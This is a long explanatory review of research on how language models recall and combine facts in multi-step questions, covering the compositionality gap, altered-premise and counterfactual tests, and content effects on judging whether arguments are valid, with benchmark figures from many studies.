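The researchers also trained a smaller model to predict which steps lack their fact. When this predictor flagged no missing facts, the system answered only 68.7% of questions correctly. The other 31.3% include residual errors, but some of those questions probably lacked a fact, because the predictor agreed with the judge on only about four in five steps.

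### What people found when they read the reasoning

Yadav and colleagues had people classify the reasoning of six models as they answered questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with the documents in the prompt. They developed seven categories based on whether a model used the right number of documents and whether its steps were correct. The second column gives what each category most likely means for a tester when the final answer is wrong.

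| Type of reasoning | What it suggests about a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Right number of documents, all steps correct | An inference error in the conclusion |
| Right number, some steps wrong | A failure to use a fact, or an error within a step |
| Too few documents, all steps correct | The model left out a needed fact |
| Too few, some steps wrong | The model left out a fact and also made a mistake |
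| All needed steps, then irrelevant ones | The model had the facts but lost track or concluded wrongly |
| Irrelevant steps before or among the needed ones | Unclear, because the needed steps may be incomplete |
| Misread question | The model was answering a different question |

An earlier version of the scheme had a separate category for correct steps followed by a wrong answer, the clearest sign of an inference error. The final version puts these cases in the first row and records separately whether the answer is correct, so a tester needs both labels to find them.

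Using too many documents was the most common problem. The annotators also marked "overthinking", meaning that a model included unhelpful details or checked the same point more than twice. On MuSiQue, they found it in 36.7% of answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.7% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Yadav and colleagues call overthinking a systematic source of wrong answers, but a model may also keep checking the documents because it can't find a fact, and harder questions probably produce both more checking and more errors.

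DeepSeek-R1 was highly accurate on MuSiQue, but a much smaller share of its responses had the right number of documents and every step correct. A tester who counted only fully correct reasoning as evidence of fact use would underestimate how often the model used the facts.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning was fully correct on 53% of two-step MuSiQue questions, but only 16% of three-step ones and 9% of four-step ones. However, the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 30, 19 and 11 questions, so the 9% would be one question out of 11, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 45% rate of early irrelevant steps on four-step questions would be five out of 11.

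Reading this much text takes about four minutes for each MuSiQue answer, so Yadav and colleagues tried GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, which was about 20 times faster. Its agreement with the human labels ranged from 46.6% for one model on MuSiQue to 92.6% for another on 2WikiMultiHopQA. High agreement was easier to reach on 2WikiMultiHopQA because most models' reasoning there was fully correct about 80% of the time. For those models, a judge that always chose "fully correct" would have agreed with people about 80% of the time. On MuSiQue, where there were more errors to classify, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement was below 80% for every model.

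## Why a repaired answer does not show that the fact was missing

Suppose a model answers "Asia" to the Nairobi question closed-book, and "Africa" once both gold facts are in the prompt. The model may still have known both facts before they were supplied. If it answers "Kenya" when asked closed-book which country Nairobi is the capital of, and "Africa" when asked which continent Kenya is in, then it went wrong in recalling or combining the facts for the longer question.

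### A three-way test

To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to ask the model each single-fact question without any facts in the prompt, and the combined question both without facts and with the correct facts.

| Single-fact questions | Combined, closed-book | Combined, gold facts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Right | Missing fact, or a stored fact that is hard to recall |
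| All right | Wrong | Right | Failed recall in combination |
| All right | Wrong | Wrong | Inference error, if the model used the supplied facts |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missing fact, and probably an inference error as well |
| At least one wrong | Right | Right | Shortcut or lucky guess |

"Failed recall in combination" means the model can state each fact when asked for it alone, but doesn't retrieve it or can't build on it when answering the combined question.

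A model that places Nairobi in Sri Lanka and answers "Asia" belongs in the top row. One that places Nairobi in Tanzania belongs in the bottom row, because Tanzania is also in Africa, so the false fact leads to the right continent. The model described at the start of this section belongs in the second row. A tester who skipped the single-fact questions couldn't distinguish it from the model that places Nairobi in Sri Lanka.

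The single-fact questions should again go in separate conversations, and the one about the continent should name Kenya even if the model got the country wrong, so that one mistake doesn't count twice.

One correct answer about a fact is weak evidence that the model knows that fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about dates and the order of events. It counted a failure to combine facts only if the model had also given consistent, correct answers to several wordings of each single-fact question. This requirement removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would have qualified with one correct answer per fact. Without it, the rate of failed combinations was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

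### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers every single-fact question correctly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and that the models consistently failed combined questions whose steps they could answer.

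Some papers describe the gap more loosely, as the drop from accuracy on single facts to accuracy on questions that combine them. This measure also counts errors caused by missing facts. A model that knows 90% of facts and combines them perfectly would get only about 81% of two-step questions right, so the looser measure would show a gap of 9 points where the stricter one shows none.

*Layer-Order Inversion* gives the counts needed to work out the strict version for two models, GPT-J-6B (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024), on MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of two to four steps.

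| Steps | GPT-J-6B: combined question wrong, out of those with every single fact right | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 298 of 531 (56%) | 420 of 1,029 (41%) |
| 3 | 366 of 499 (73%) | 477 of 807 (59%) |
| 4 | 178 of 220 (81%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

Llama 3 8B failed 2,214 combined questions, and for 1,294 of them (58%) it had correctly answered the separate question about each fact. If supplying the correct facts in the prompt repaired all 2,214 errors, a tester who attributed every repair to a missing fact would be wrong more often than right. The share is lower for GPT-J-6B (34%) because that older model more often failed a question about one of the individual facts too.

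Wrong answers can suggest this kind of failure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) used 20 two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of Hamlet's country. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions as first worded. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, which is "Denmark" in the Hamlet example.

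Models that know facts equally well can also differ greatly in how well they combine them. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 both reliably answered about 88% of their single-fact questions. Qwen3-8B failed none of the 17 two-fact questions that passed their checks, while DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand.

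Shortcuts raise closed-book scores, which can make the gap look smaller than it is. To prevent this, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

### Later models, with and without written reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. It fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion parameter versions. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering. DeepSeek's models differed less, at 41% for V3 and 31% for the reasoning model R1.

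R1 could write out the steps, so it would be surprising if it really failed almost a third of the time to combine two facts it knew. The test may explain some of these failures. The standard prompt shows ten input-output pairs, and the model has to work out how they are related, for example that the year paired with a book title is the author's year of birth. Another task asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite and accepts only an exact match, although many words have several opposites. A model could easily get both steps right separately, then be marked wrong on the combined task for choosing a different opposite.

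Comparing one model with and without written steps is more informative. Yu and colleagues found that models failed to combine facts only a third to a fifth as often when they could write out their reasoning. Most of those models' errors therefore came from having to answer immediately, since they could recall and combine the facts when they wrote out the steps.

More recent models do better without written steps, but the gap remains. On questions built from facts the models already know, Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Gemini's three-step figure is close to 0.6 × 0.6, which is what we'd expect if it made each link between two facts correctly 60% of the time.

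### Facts learned apart and facts in the prompt

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* allows a cleaner test because it uses invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had learned. They made up 693 sets of three names, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, wording each fact in 30 ways and keeping the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents.

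For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine the facts. The test used combined questions from the other 243 sets.

The models answered the single-fact questions perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The facts were in the weights and the models could combine them in writing, so neither a missing fact nor a general inability to draw the conclusion can explain the failure.

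The researchers then gave Llama 3 8B the facts in its prompt instead, mixed with the same kinds of facts about ten other couples. It could answer some of the questions without writing out steps. This version of Llama hadn't been trained on the facts, so the comparison isn't quite of the same model under two conditions. But it shows how gold facts could repair an answer even when the model has already stored them.

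Training on both facts in the same document also raised accuracy above chance, but accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other couples separated the two. This probably matters for the Nairobi question, since many documents mention Nairobi, Kenya and Africa together. A model may combine these facts easily and still fail to combine equally well-learned facts that never appeared side by side in its training data.

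In another experiment, only one of the two facts was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. It correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the real facts, and roughly 20% of the combined questions when it did not write out intermediate steps. If combining the facts never failed, and success on one fact was independent of success on the other, it should have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly. So it probably failed about two-thirds of the combined questions for which it could answer both single-fact questions.

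But putting facts in the prompt doesn't always produce a correct answer. Meng and colleagues supplied both gold documents and still found that the model failed up to 18% of two-step questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts about family relationships, positions and numbers, and kept the 36 of 165 cases in which it answered every sub-question correctly. They report that it failed the combined question in 88.9% of these, though the figures for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%.

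By either count, most of these look like inference errors. Yu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is combining facts rather than looking them up. But their closed-book questions were about real dates, so the two conditions differed in subject and difficulty as well as in where the facts came from. To support their conclusion, they would have to supply the dates for the questions that the models failed closed-book.

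### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A wrong answer to a single-fact question doesn't prove that the fact is missing either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected about 4.5 million responses. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may say where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

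To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and stopped just before the answer. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right in either version. To count as known, a fact had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the Wikipedia text, two asking for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse.

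GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this definition, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% even with it. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, storage failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a stored fact has to pass only one of two tests and a known fact has to pass all four. But the gap remains even on the easier questions, those in the original direction, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored, compared with 74% in reverse. When the reverse questions were multiple-choice, most models did no worse on them than on questions in the original direction, which suggests that they could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

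Obscure facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but without reasoning it could recall 84.6% and 63.3% of these, respectively. A tester could easily mistake many of the obscure facts for missing ones, especially if supplying them repaired the answer.

The Wikipedia text in the storage test helped models produce the answer without containing it. A supplied sentence could likewise help a model recall a neighbouring fact. For example, "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" might prompt it to recall that Kenya is in Africa. This suggests a control in which the tester supplies related text with the needed fact removed. If the model then answers correctly, it had probably stored the fact, unless the text made it easy to guess.

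When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Each question needed only one fact, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helped the models find that fact rather than derive it from others. If so, an answer that becomes right when the model writes out its steps may have been wrong because the model failed to recall a fact, so it shouldn't automatically count as a repaired inference.

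### Where recall breaks down inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. If the layers handle a two-step question in order, they have to identify Kenya, the bridge entity, early enough for later layers to look up its continent. The usual explanation for failures, from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), is that they identify it too late.

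*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tests a related idea, that models store some facts in the wrong order across their layers. If models spread facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be around 50%, but the measured accuracy was well below that. Training the facts for the first step into early layers and those for the second into later ones still left accuracy without written steps close to chance.

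Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked for the bridge entity directly by copying a model's internal state at one word into another prompt and checking whether the model then named the entity. All their questions had two steps, and the models had answered both single-fact questions correctly. They separated failures where the model could answer some other two-step question with the same bridge and second step from failures where it could answer none. The table shows how often they found each entity inside Llama 3 8B.

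| Entity and position | Combined question right | Wrong, but right with another first step | Wrong with every first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, at the end of the words describing it | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Bridge, at the end of the question | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Answer, at the end of the question | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

In the last column, the bridge seldom appears at the end of the question, where the model needs it. When it does, it first appears around layer 21 of 32 on average, compared with layer 13 for right answers, which is consistent with it arriving too late. In the middle column, the bridge usually does appear there, and by about layer 10, so lateness can't be the cause. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal is too weak to trigger the second step.

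Both explanations were tested by changing the model's internal state. Strengthening the signal worked better for the failures in the middle column, and copying the bridge to the end of the question usually worked better for those in the last column. This is good evidence that the model had the information but didn't get it to the right place in a usable form.

The detection rates alone are less convincing. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge was detected at the end of the question more often in the middle group (63.7%) than when the answer was right (52.9%). In Llama, the bridge was also detected less often at the end of the bridge's description in the last group, so some of those failures may have begun at the first step.

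*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the assumption that models take the steps in order. On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became detectable at about layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6. On two-step questions, the bridge entity came first, so the findings don't directly contradict those of Yao and colleagues. The paper proposes that early layers loosely recall many facts that fit the question, and later layers pick out the answer. If so, a model that knows each individual fact can still fail because it recalls the later facts too weakly or doesn't pick out the answer strongly enough.

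Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found no trace of the director's name in its internal states. Across their tasks, traces of the intermediate step were only weakly related to accuracy. A model may therefore link the film to the year directly, so the absence of such traces doesn't show that recall has failed.

These studies mostly examined models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the details may differ in larger ones. But gold facts could repair the error under any of these accounts. When "Kenya" is in the prompt, the model can use the word without first having to produce it internally, in time and strongly enough.

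### What a repair establishes

If supplying the gold facts reliably repairs an answer, and irrelevant text of the same length doesn't, then poor access to the facts was a cause of the error. When answering from memory, the model couldn't access something it needed, or couldn't access it in a usable form. In the simple model of the two scores, $a$ is the chance of this kind of access, so a low $a$ doesn't mean that the facts are absent from the weights.

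A repair also suggests that the model can draw the conclusion when the prompt supplies the facts, provided it didn't copy or guess the answer. The repair doesn't show that the model could draw the same conclusion from memory, since the prompt may have made the facts easier to combine as well as to recall.

A tester can also ask the combined question closed-book again and let the model write out its steps. If the model writes "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, and Kenya is in Africa" and answers correctly, it had both facts but failed when it had to answer immediately. If it writes "Sri Lanka" instead of "Kenya", it has a false fact or recalled the wrong one, and the single-fact question can help decide which. If it writes both facts correctly and still answers "Asia", it has probably made an inference error that the gold-fact condition would have hidden.

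A search tool may help whether a fact is missing or just hard to recall. But if the model already answers the single-fact question reliably, training it on the fact again may do little, and letting it reason before answering could be enough. TRACK's method supplies only the facts a model gets wrong when asked about each one separately, so it would not help a model that answers all of those questions correctly.

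## Building and scoring altered premises

When every fact in the prompt is true, reasoning from the prompt and answering from memory both give "Africa" for the Nairobi question. If the prompt makes Nairobi the capital of Peru, the two methods give different answers, so a tester can tell which one the model used, provided the premise and the answer key are sound.

### Facts, rules and suppositions

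The Peru premise changes one fact and leaves the rest of the task the same, so the model has to combine a false fact with a true one.

A tester can also change a rule, such as the base used in arithmetic. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 25 and 38 in base 9, the model adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine with four left over. It writes 4, carries 1 and gets 64. The memory answer is 63, the sum in ordinary arithmetic. Using base 9 conflicts with how models normally interpret written numbers, but it isn't false of the real world as the Peru premise is.

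Phrasing a premise as a supposition makes clear that it is hypothetical. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) used sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", then measured whether a model rated families as more likely to feed cats cabbages or fish.

Causal counterfactuals, as defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a different task because the model must first infer unseen conditions from what actually happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that o4-mini scored less than half on these in code, although it was nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change.

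### Which other facts have to change

If Nairobi is the capital of Peru, then presumably Lima isn't, and Kenya must have a different capital. The tester can leave most of this unsettled, as long as nothing else in the prompt supports a different answer. When the question is which continent Nairobi is in, a passage that still mentions "the Kenyan capital, Nairobi" gives the model two conflicting premises, and "Africa" is as defensible as "South America".

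The wording of the question matters too. It should ask about the country, because the premise doesn't settle whether the city itself has moved.

Inconsistent premises can make a model look uncooperative. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) replaces terms in a problem with made-up words to see which premises a model's reasoning depends on. In the first version, a fault in generating the problems broke the chain of premises, and Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the break instead of completing the chain. With the fault corrected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the chain. The model had also changed because Sonnet 4 was no longer available, but the paper attributes the earlier responses to the fault.

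The tester also has to decide whether to supply the second fact, that Peru is in South America. Without it, the model may fail because it lacks the fact, but including it lets the model copy the answer from the prompt. Adding "Kenya is in Africa" puts both continents in the prompt, so the model has to use the altered fact to choose between them. Suppositions often rely on the model to recall the second fact. For example, the sentences about cats don't state that vegetarians eat cabbages and not fish.

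### Where the answer key comes from

A program can usually calculate the answers under a changed rule. The tester should then remove any question that has the same answer under the original rule. In base 9, for example, 12 + 23 is 35, as in base 10, because neither column adds up to 9 or more. About a quarter of two-digit sums have the same answer in both bases.

Questions that have the same answer under the original and altered premises can hide most of an effect. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models to write programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's success rate on 164 problems fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. But on 111 of them, the original program would have passed under either rule. GPT-4 fell only from about 90% to 81% on those 111, and from 82.5% to 40.5% on the other 53.

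One way to alter facts is to take an argument with a known answer and replace its content while keeping its form. If premises about dogs entail a conclusion, the same premises about headphones entail the matching conclusion, however absurd they are, so the original answer key still applies.

When the form doesn't settle the answer, people have to judge. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023), a set of 3,000 short arguments, takes some of its labels from an expert-built dataset. For the rest, three crowdworkers rated whether each statement was true and whether each conclusion followed, and the majority rating became the label. The labels can still be wrong. The paper's first example marks "copper is magnetic" as true, so a tester who relied on it would treat a false premise as true.

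*KOR-Bench* (2024) takes its rules from 25 works of anime, television, film and games. Its 250 multiple-choice questions are written so that the answer in the story differs from the real-life one, which makes it easy to count answers based on real-world knowledge instead of the story's rules. But models were probably trained on text about many of these works, so they may have learned the stories' rules as well as the real ones.

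Some questions have no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Each model's result is the average of two scores from GPT-5.4, one for how many of the causal links in an answer are supported by its own text, and one for how well the answer meets a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%. GPT-5.4 also extracts the links, so a link that it misread could lower the score of the model under test.

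### Four outcomes

With a single right answer, each response to an altered premise falls into one of four groups.

| Outcome | Nairobi as capital of Peru | 25 + 38 in base 9 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that follows from the premise | South America | 64 | The model used the premise, unless it guessed or copied |
| Memory answer | Africa | 63 | The model didn't use the premise, or lost it partway |
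| Another wrong answer | Asia | 54 (forgot to carry) | Possibly an inference error |
| Rejection | "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya." | "I can only add in base 10." | The model drew no conclusion to assess |

Scoring only for accuracy combines the last three groups, though only the third is likely to contain inference errors. A test with two possible answers has the same problem. If the only options are cabbages and fish, a model that reasons badly from the premise gives the same answer as one that ignores it.

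A long answer can follow an altered premise at first and then return to real-world assumptions, which Wang and colleagues call "premise drift". For example, a history of a world without smartphones might later mention people booking taxis on their phones.

A model may choose the answer that follows from the premise because of word association. "Vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely whether or not the model understands the supposition. To check, Li and colleagues kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. The table gives the percentage of about 10,000 such items on which each model preferred the answer that matched the supposition.

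| Model | "Because cats are carnivores" | "If cats were vegetarians" | The same, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 28.0 |
| MPNet | 15.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 26.5 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 | 29.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 14.3 | 34.2 | 39.4 |

In the middle column, MPNet looks almost as good as GPT-3. The last column shows that MPNet was mostly responding to the word "vegetarians", since it still preferred cabbages when the sentence was about reality. All five models are now very old, but the control is still useful. A tester could keep the Peru premise and ask for the real continent of the country whose capital is Nairobi. A model that answers "South America" to both this question and the original may just be associating "South America" with "Peru".

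### Whether rejecting a premise is an error

Suppose a model is told that Nairobi is in Peru and replies only that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. In ordinary use this is often the best response, because the user is more likely to be mistaken than to be posing a puzzle, and answering "South America" would leave the mistake uncorrected. The reply also shows that the model read the premise and noticed the conflict, which a bare "Africa" doesn't.

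On the other hand, a tester who leaves rejections out of the score lets the model skip questions it might have got wrong. If a model rejects only the premises it finds hard to reason from, its score on the rest will be too high.

The prompt's instructions should determine how to score a model's rejection of a premise. If the prompt includes an instruction to treat the statements as true even where they are false in the real world, a rejection is a failure to follow instructions. Without that instruction, a rejection is a reasonable reading of an unclear request. Neither is an inference error, because the model hasn't drawn a conclusion from the premise. If the premises don't connect to each other, as in the faulty problems given to Claude Sonnet 4, the model is right to point this out.

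It's best to report rejections separately. Suppose that on 100 questions a model gives 70 answers that follow from the premise, 10 memory answers, 8 other wrong answers and 12 rejections. Its accuracy is 70% if rejections count as wrong and about 80% if the tester leaves them out, but either way only 8 answers are candidates for inference errors. A reply such as "Nairobi is really in Kenya, but under your premise the answer is South America" counts as an answer that follows from the premise, not as a rejection.

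An explicit instruction also changes what the test measures, because the result then shows what the model can do when told to ignore its memory and accept the premise. Testers who want to know what it does without the instruction need a second run that omits it.

### The drops in *Reasoning or Reciting?*

Wu and colleagues compared how the leading models of early 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2) performed on the usual and altered versions of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess and music. They argued that a model with a general procedure for addition should be able to add in any base, while one that had learned a procedure specific to base 10 should do much worse in other bases.

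A model could also fail because it hadn't understood the altered rule. To check for this, the researchers gave each task a simpler companion question. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, which tests whether the model carries at the right point. The table gives GPT-4's results, in percent, when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Check |
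|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
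| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises made false | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

In chess, half the openings were legal, so 53.6% is close to guessing, although GPT-4 could always state where the swapped pieces started.

The checks make it unlikely that misunderstanding caused most of the errors, but they have the same weakness as asking a model to repeat a supplied fact. A model may correctly give 10 as the number after 8 in base 9 and still use ordinary arithmetic when adding two numbers. The published accuracies don't separate ordinary sums such as 63, which would be memory answers, from failed attempts at base 9 such as 54, which may be inference errors.

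The logic task is the closest to the Peru premise, and it had the smallest drop in the table, equal to 13 of its 81 questions. Its check is also different, because the model must say whether the original or the rewritten premise is true. This seems to show that the model recognises the false premise as false, but not that it will reason from it.

### Memorised procedures or less practised tasks

Wu and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned procedures too specific to the usual versions. They acknowledge that the altered tasks may simply be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

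Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain some of the results. In two-digit addition, GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11, although base 16 has more unfamiliar digits. Base 16 is common in computing, so more practice with it is the more likely explanation. With four-digit numbers, the scores were nearly equal, at 9.1% and 8.9%. When the compass was turned by 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9%, but PaLM-2 scored 91%, slightly above its 84% on the usual version, so the turned compass can't be hard enough in itself to explain GPT-4's score.

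Other results suggest that GPT-4 could do much of the altered task after seeing worked examples. One example in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. The gap between base 9 and base 10 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5, but by then adding examples was barely narrowing it. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

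A similar dispute concerned analogies. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, gave GPT models letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet starts x, y, l, k, w, the letter after k is w. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and the critics concluded that the models' earlier success had depended on familiar material.

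In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the puzzles also require counting, which language models do badly. A model has to find each letter's position in the shuffled list before it can identify the pattern. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it typically used to look up those positions, it did about as well as people. The puzzles were harder for both people and GPT-4 without code when the pattern skipped a letter.

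However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the code. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code could reason at length and typically did. When it declined to answer, the researchers reran it until it did. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the written reasoning or the repeated attempts.

Webb and colleagues are right that a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the ability that failed. A tester looking for inference errors can address this by measuring the extra demand separately, for instance by asking only for a letter's position, and by sorting the wrong answers. If most are memory answers, the model was applying the usual rule. Difficulty or lack of practice is more likely if most are failed attempts at the altered rule.

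### Crossing validity with belief

Another design has the model judge whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The design varies validity independently of whether the conclusion is believable. For example, "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid. Replacing "are professors" with "also write essays" leaves it invalid, but people accept that version more often because they already believe its conclusion.

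Psychologists call this a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people called invalid arguments with believable conclusions valid about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues tested people and several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on three kinds of new problems.

In the easiest task, a prompt such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." offered a choice between concluding that seas are bigger than puddles and concluding that seas are smaller. People and models both did well, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy. On syllogisms like the one about students, people and every model were more accurate when belief supported the right answer. Most of the effect came from accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. These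 results changed little when the researchers removed the instructions before the question.

The last problem was Wason's card task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. People and models both tended to do better with a realistic rule, such as one about drinking age. Models were generally more accurate than people, but they made different mistakes, choosing cards like F more often than people did. The similar pattern in accuracy therefore doesn't show that models and people reason in the same way.

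If people who understand an argument's form still do worse when its content is unbelievable, a similar drop in a model's performance doesn't prove that the model can't reason from the form.

BaRDa crosses the same two factors, using statements about science. In one example, the premises "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts water" lead to the conclusion "armor conducts water". The inference is valid, although the second premise and the conclusion are false. The table shows how GPT-4 did on each combination.

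| Argument | Statements | Right judgment | What a model that goes by belief would say | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | All true | Valid | Valid | 92.1% |
| Valid | At least one false | Valid | Invalid | 75.2% |
| Invalid | All true | Invalid | Valid | 42.1% |
| Invalid | At least one false | Invalid | Invalid | 90.0% |

GPT-4 scored 79.2% for reasoning overall, but it was right about 91% of the time when judging by belief would have given the right answer and about 60% when it would have given the wrong one. The problem was larger for invalid arguments, as Lampinen and colleagues also found. GPT-4 accepted 58% of invalid arguments when every statement was true, but only 10% when one was false.

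Some of this may be due to the items, since the four groups contain different arguments. BaRDa also counts an argument as valid if a person would reasonably accept it, which is harder to judge when the conclusion is obviously true.

The invalid arguments also help identify a model that calls every argument valid. The smallest GPT-3 model tested was right on about 96% of the valid arguments but at most 17% of the invalid ones. It would have scored higher than GPT-4 on a test made only of valid arguments with altered premises.

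### Models that reason before answering

The content effect on syllogisms has almost disappeared in the best recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on 160 arguments. The strongest were less than 2 points more accurate when belief supported the right judgment than when it conflicted with it. For weaker models, the difference was as much as 46.9 points.

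The small gaps may understate the effect. Based on the published totals, 58 of the 78 arguments that conflict with belief are valid, with unbelievable or abstract conclusions. The other 20 are invalid with believable conclusions, the combination that misled GPT-4 and earlier models most. A model could get four more of those 20 wrong, and its accuracy on all 78 would fall by only about 5 percentage points.

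*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in Japanese. GPT-5-mini scored about 99.7% and Qwen3-32B about 99%, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. But the dataset is built from valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so a model that tends to label every argument valid would also score well.

Bias towards prior beliefs persists in tasks where new evidence should change a model's conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning from rules that allow exceptions and found significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Despite its near-perfect results in Japanese, GPT-5-mini had a bias score of 0.67 on one type of reasoning, though almost zero on the other. Extended reasoning suppressed Qwen3-32B's bias.

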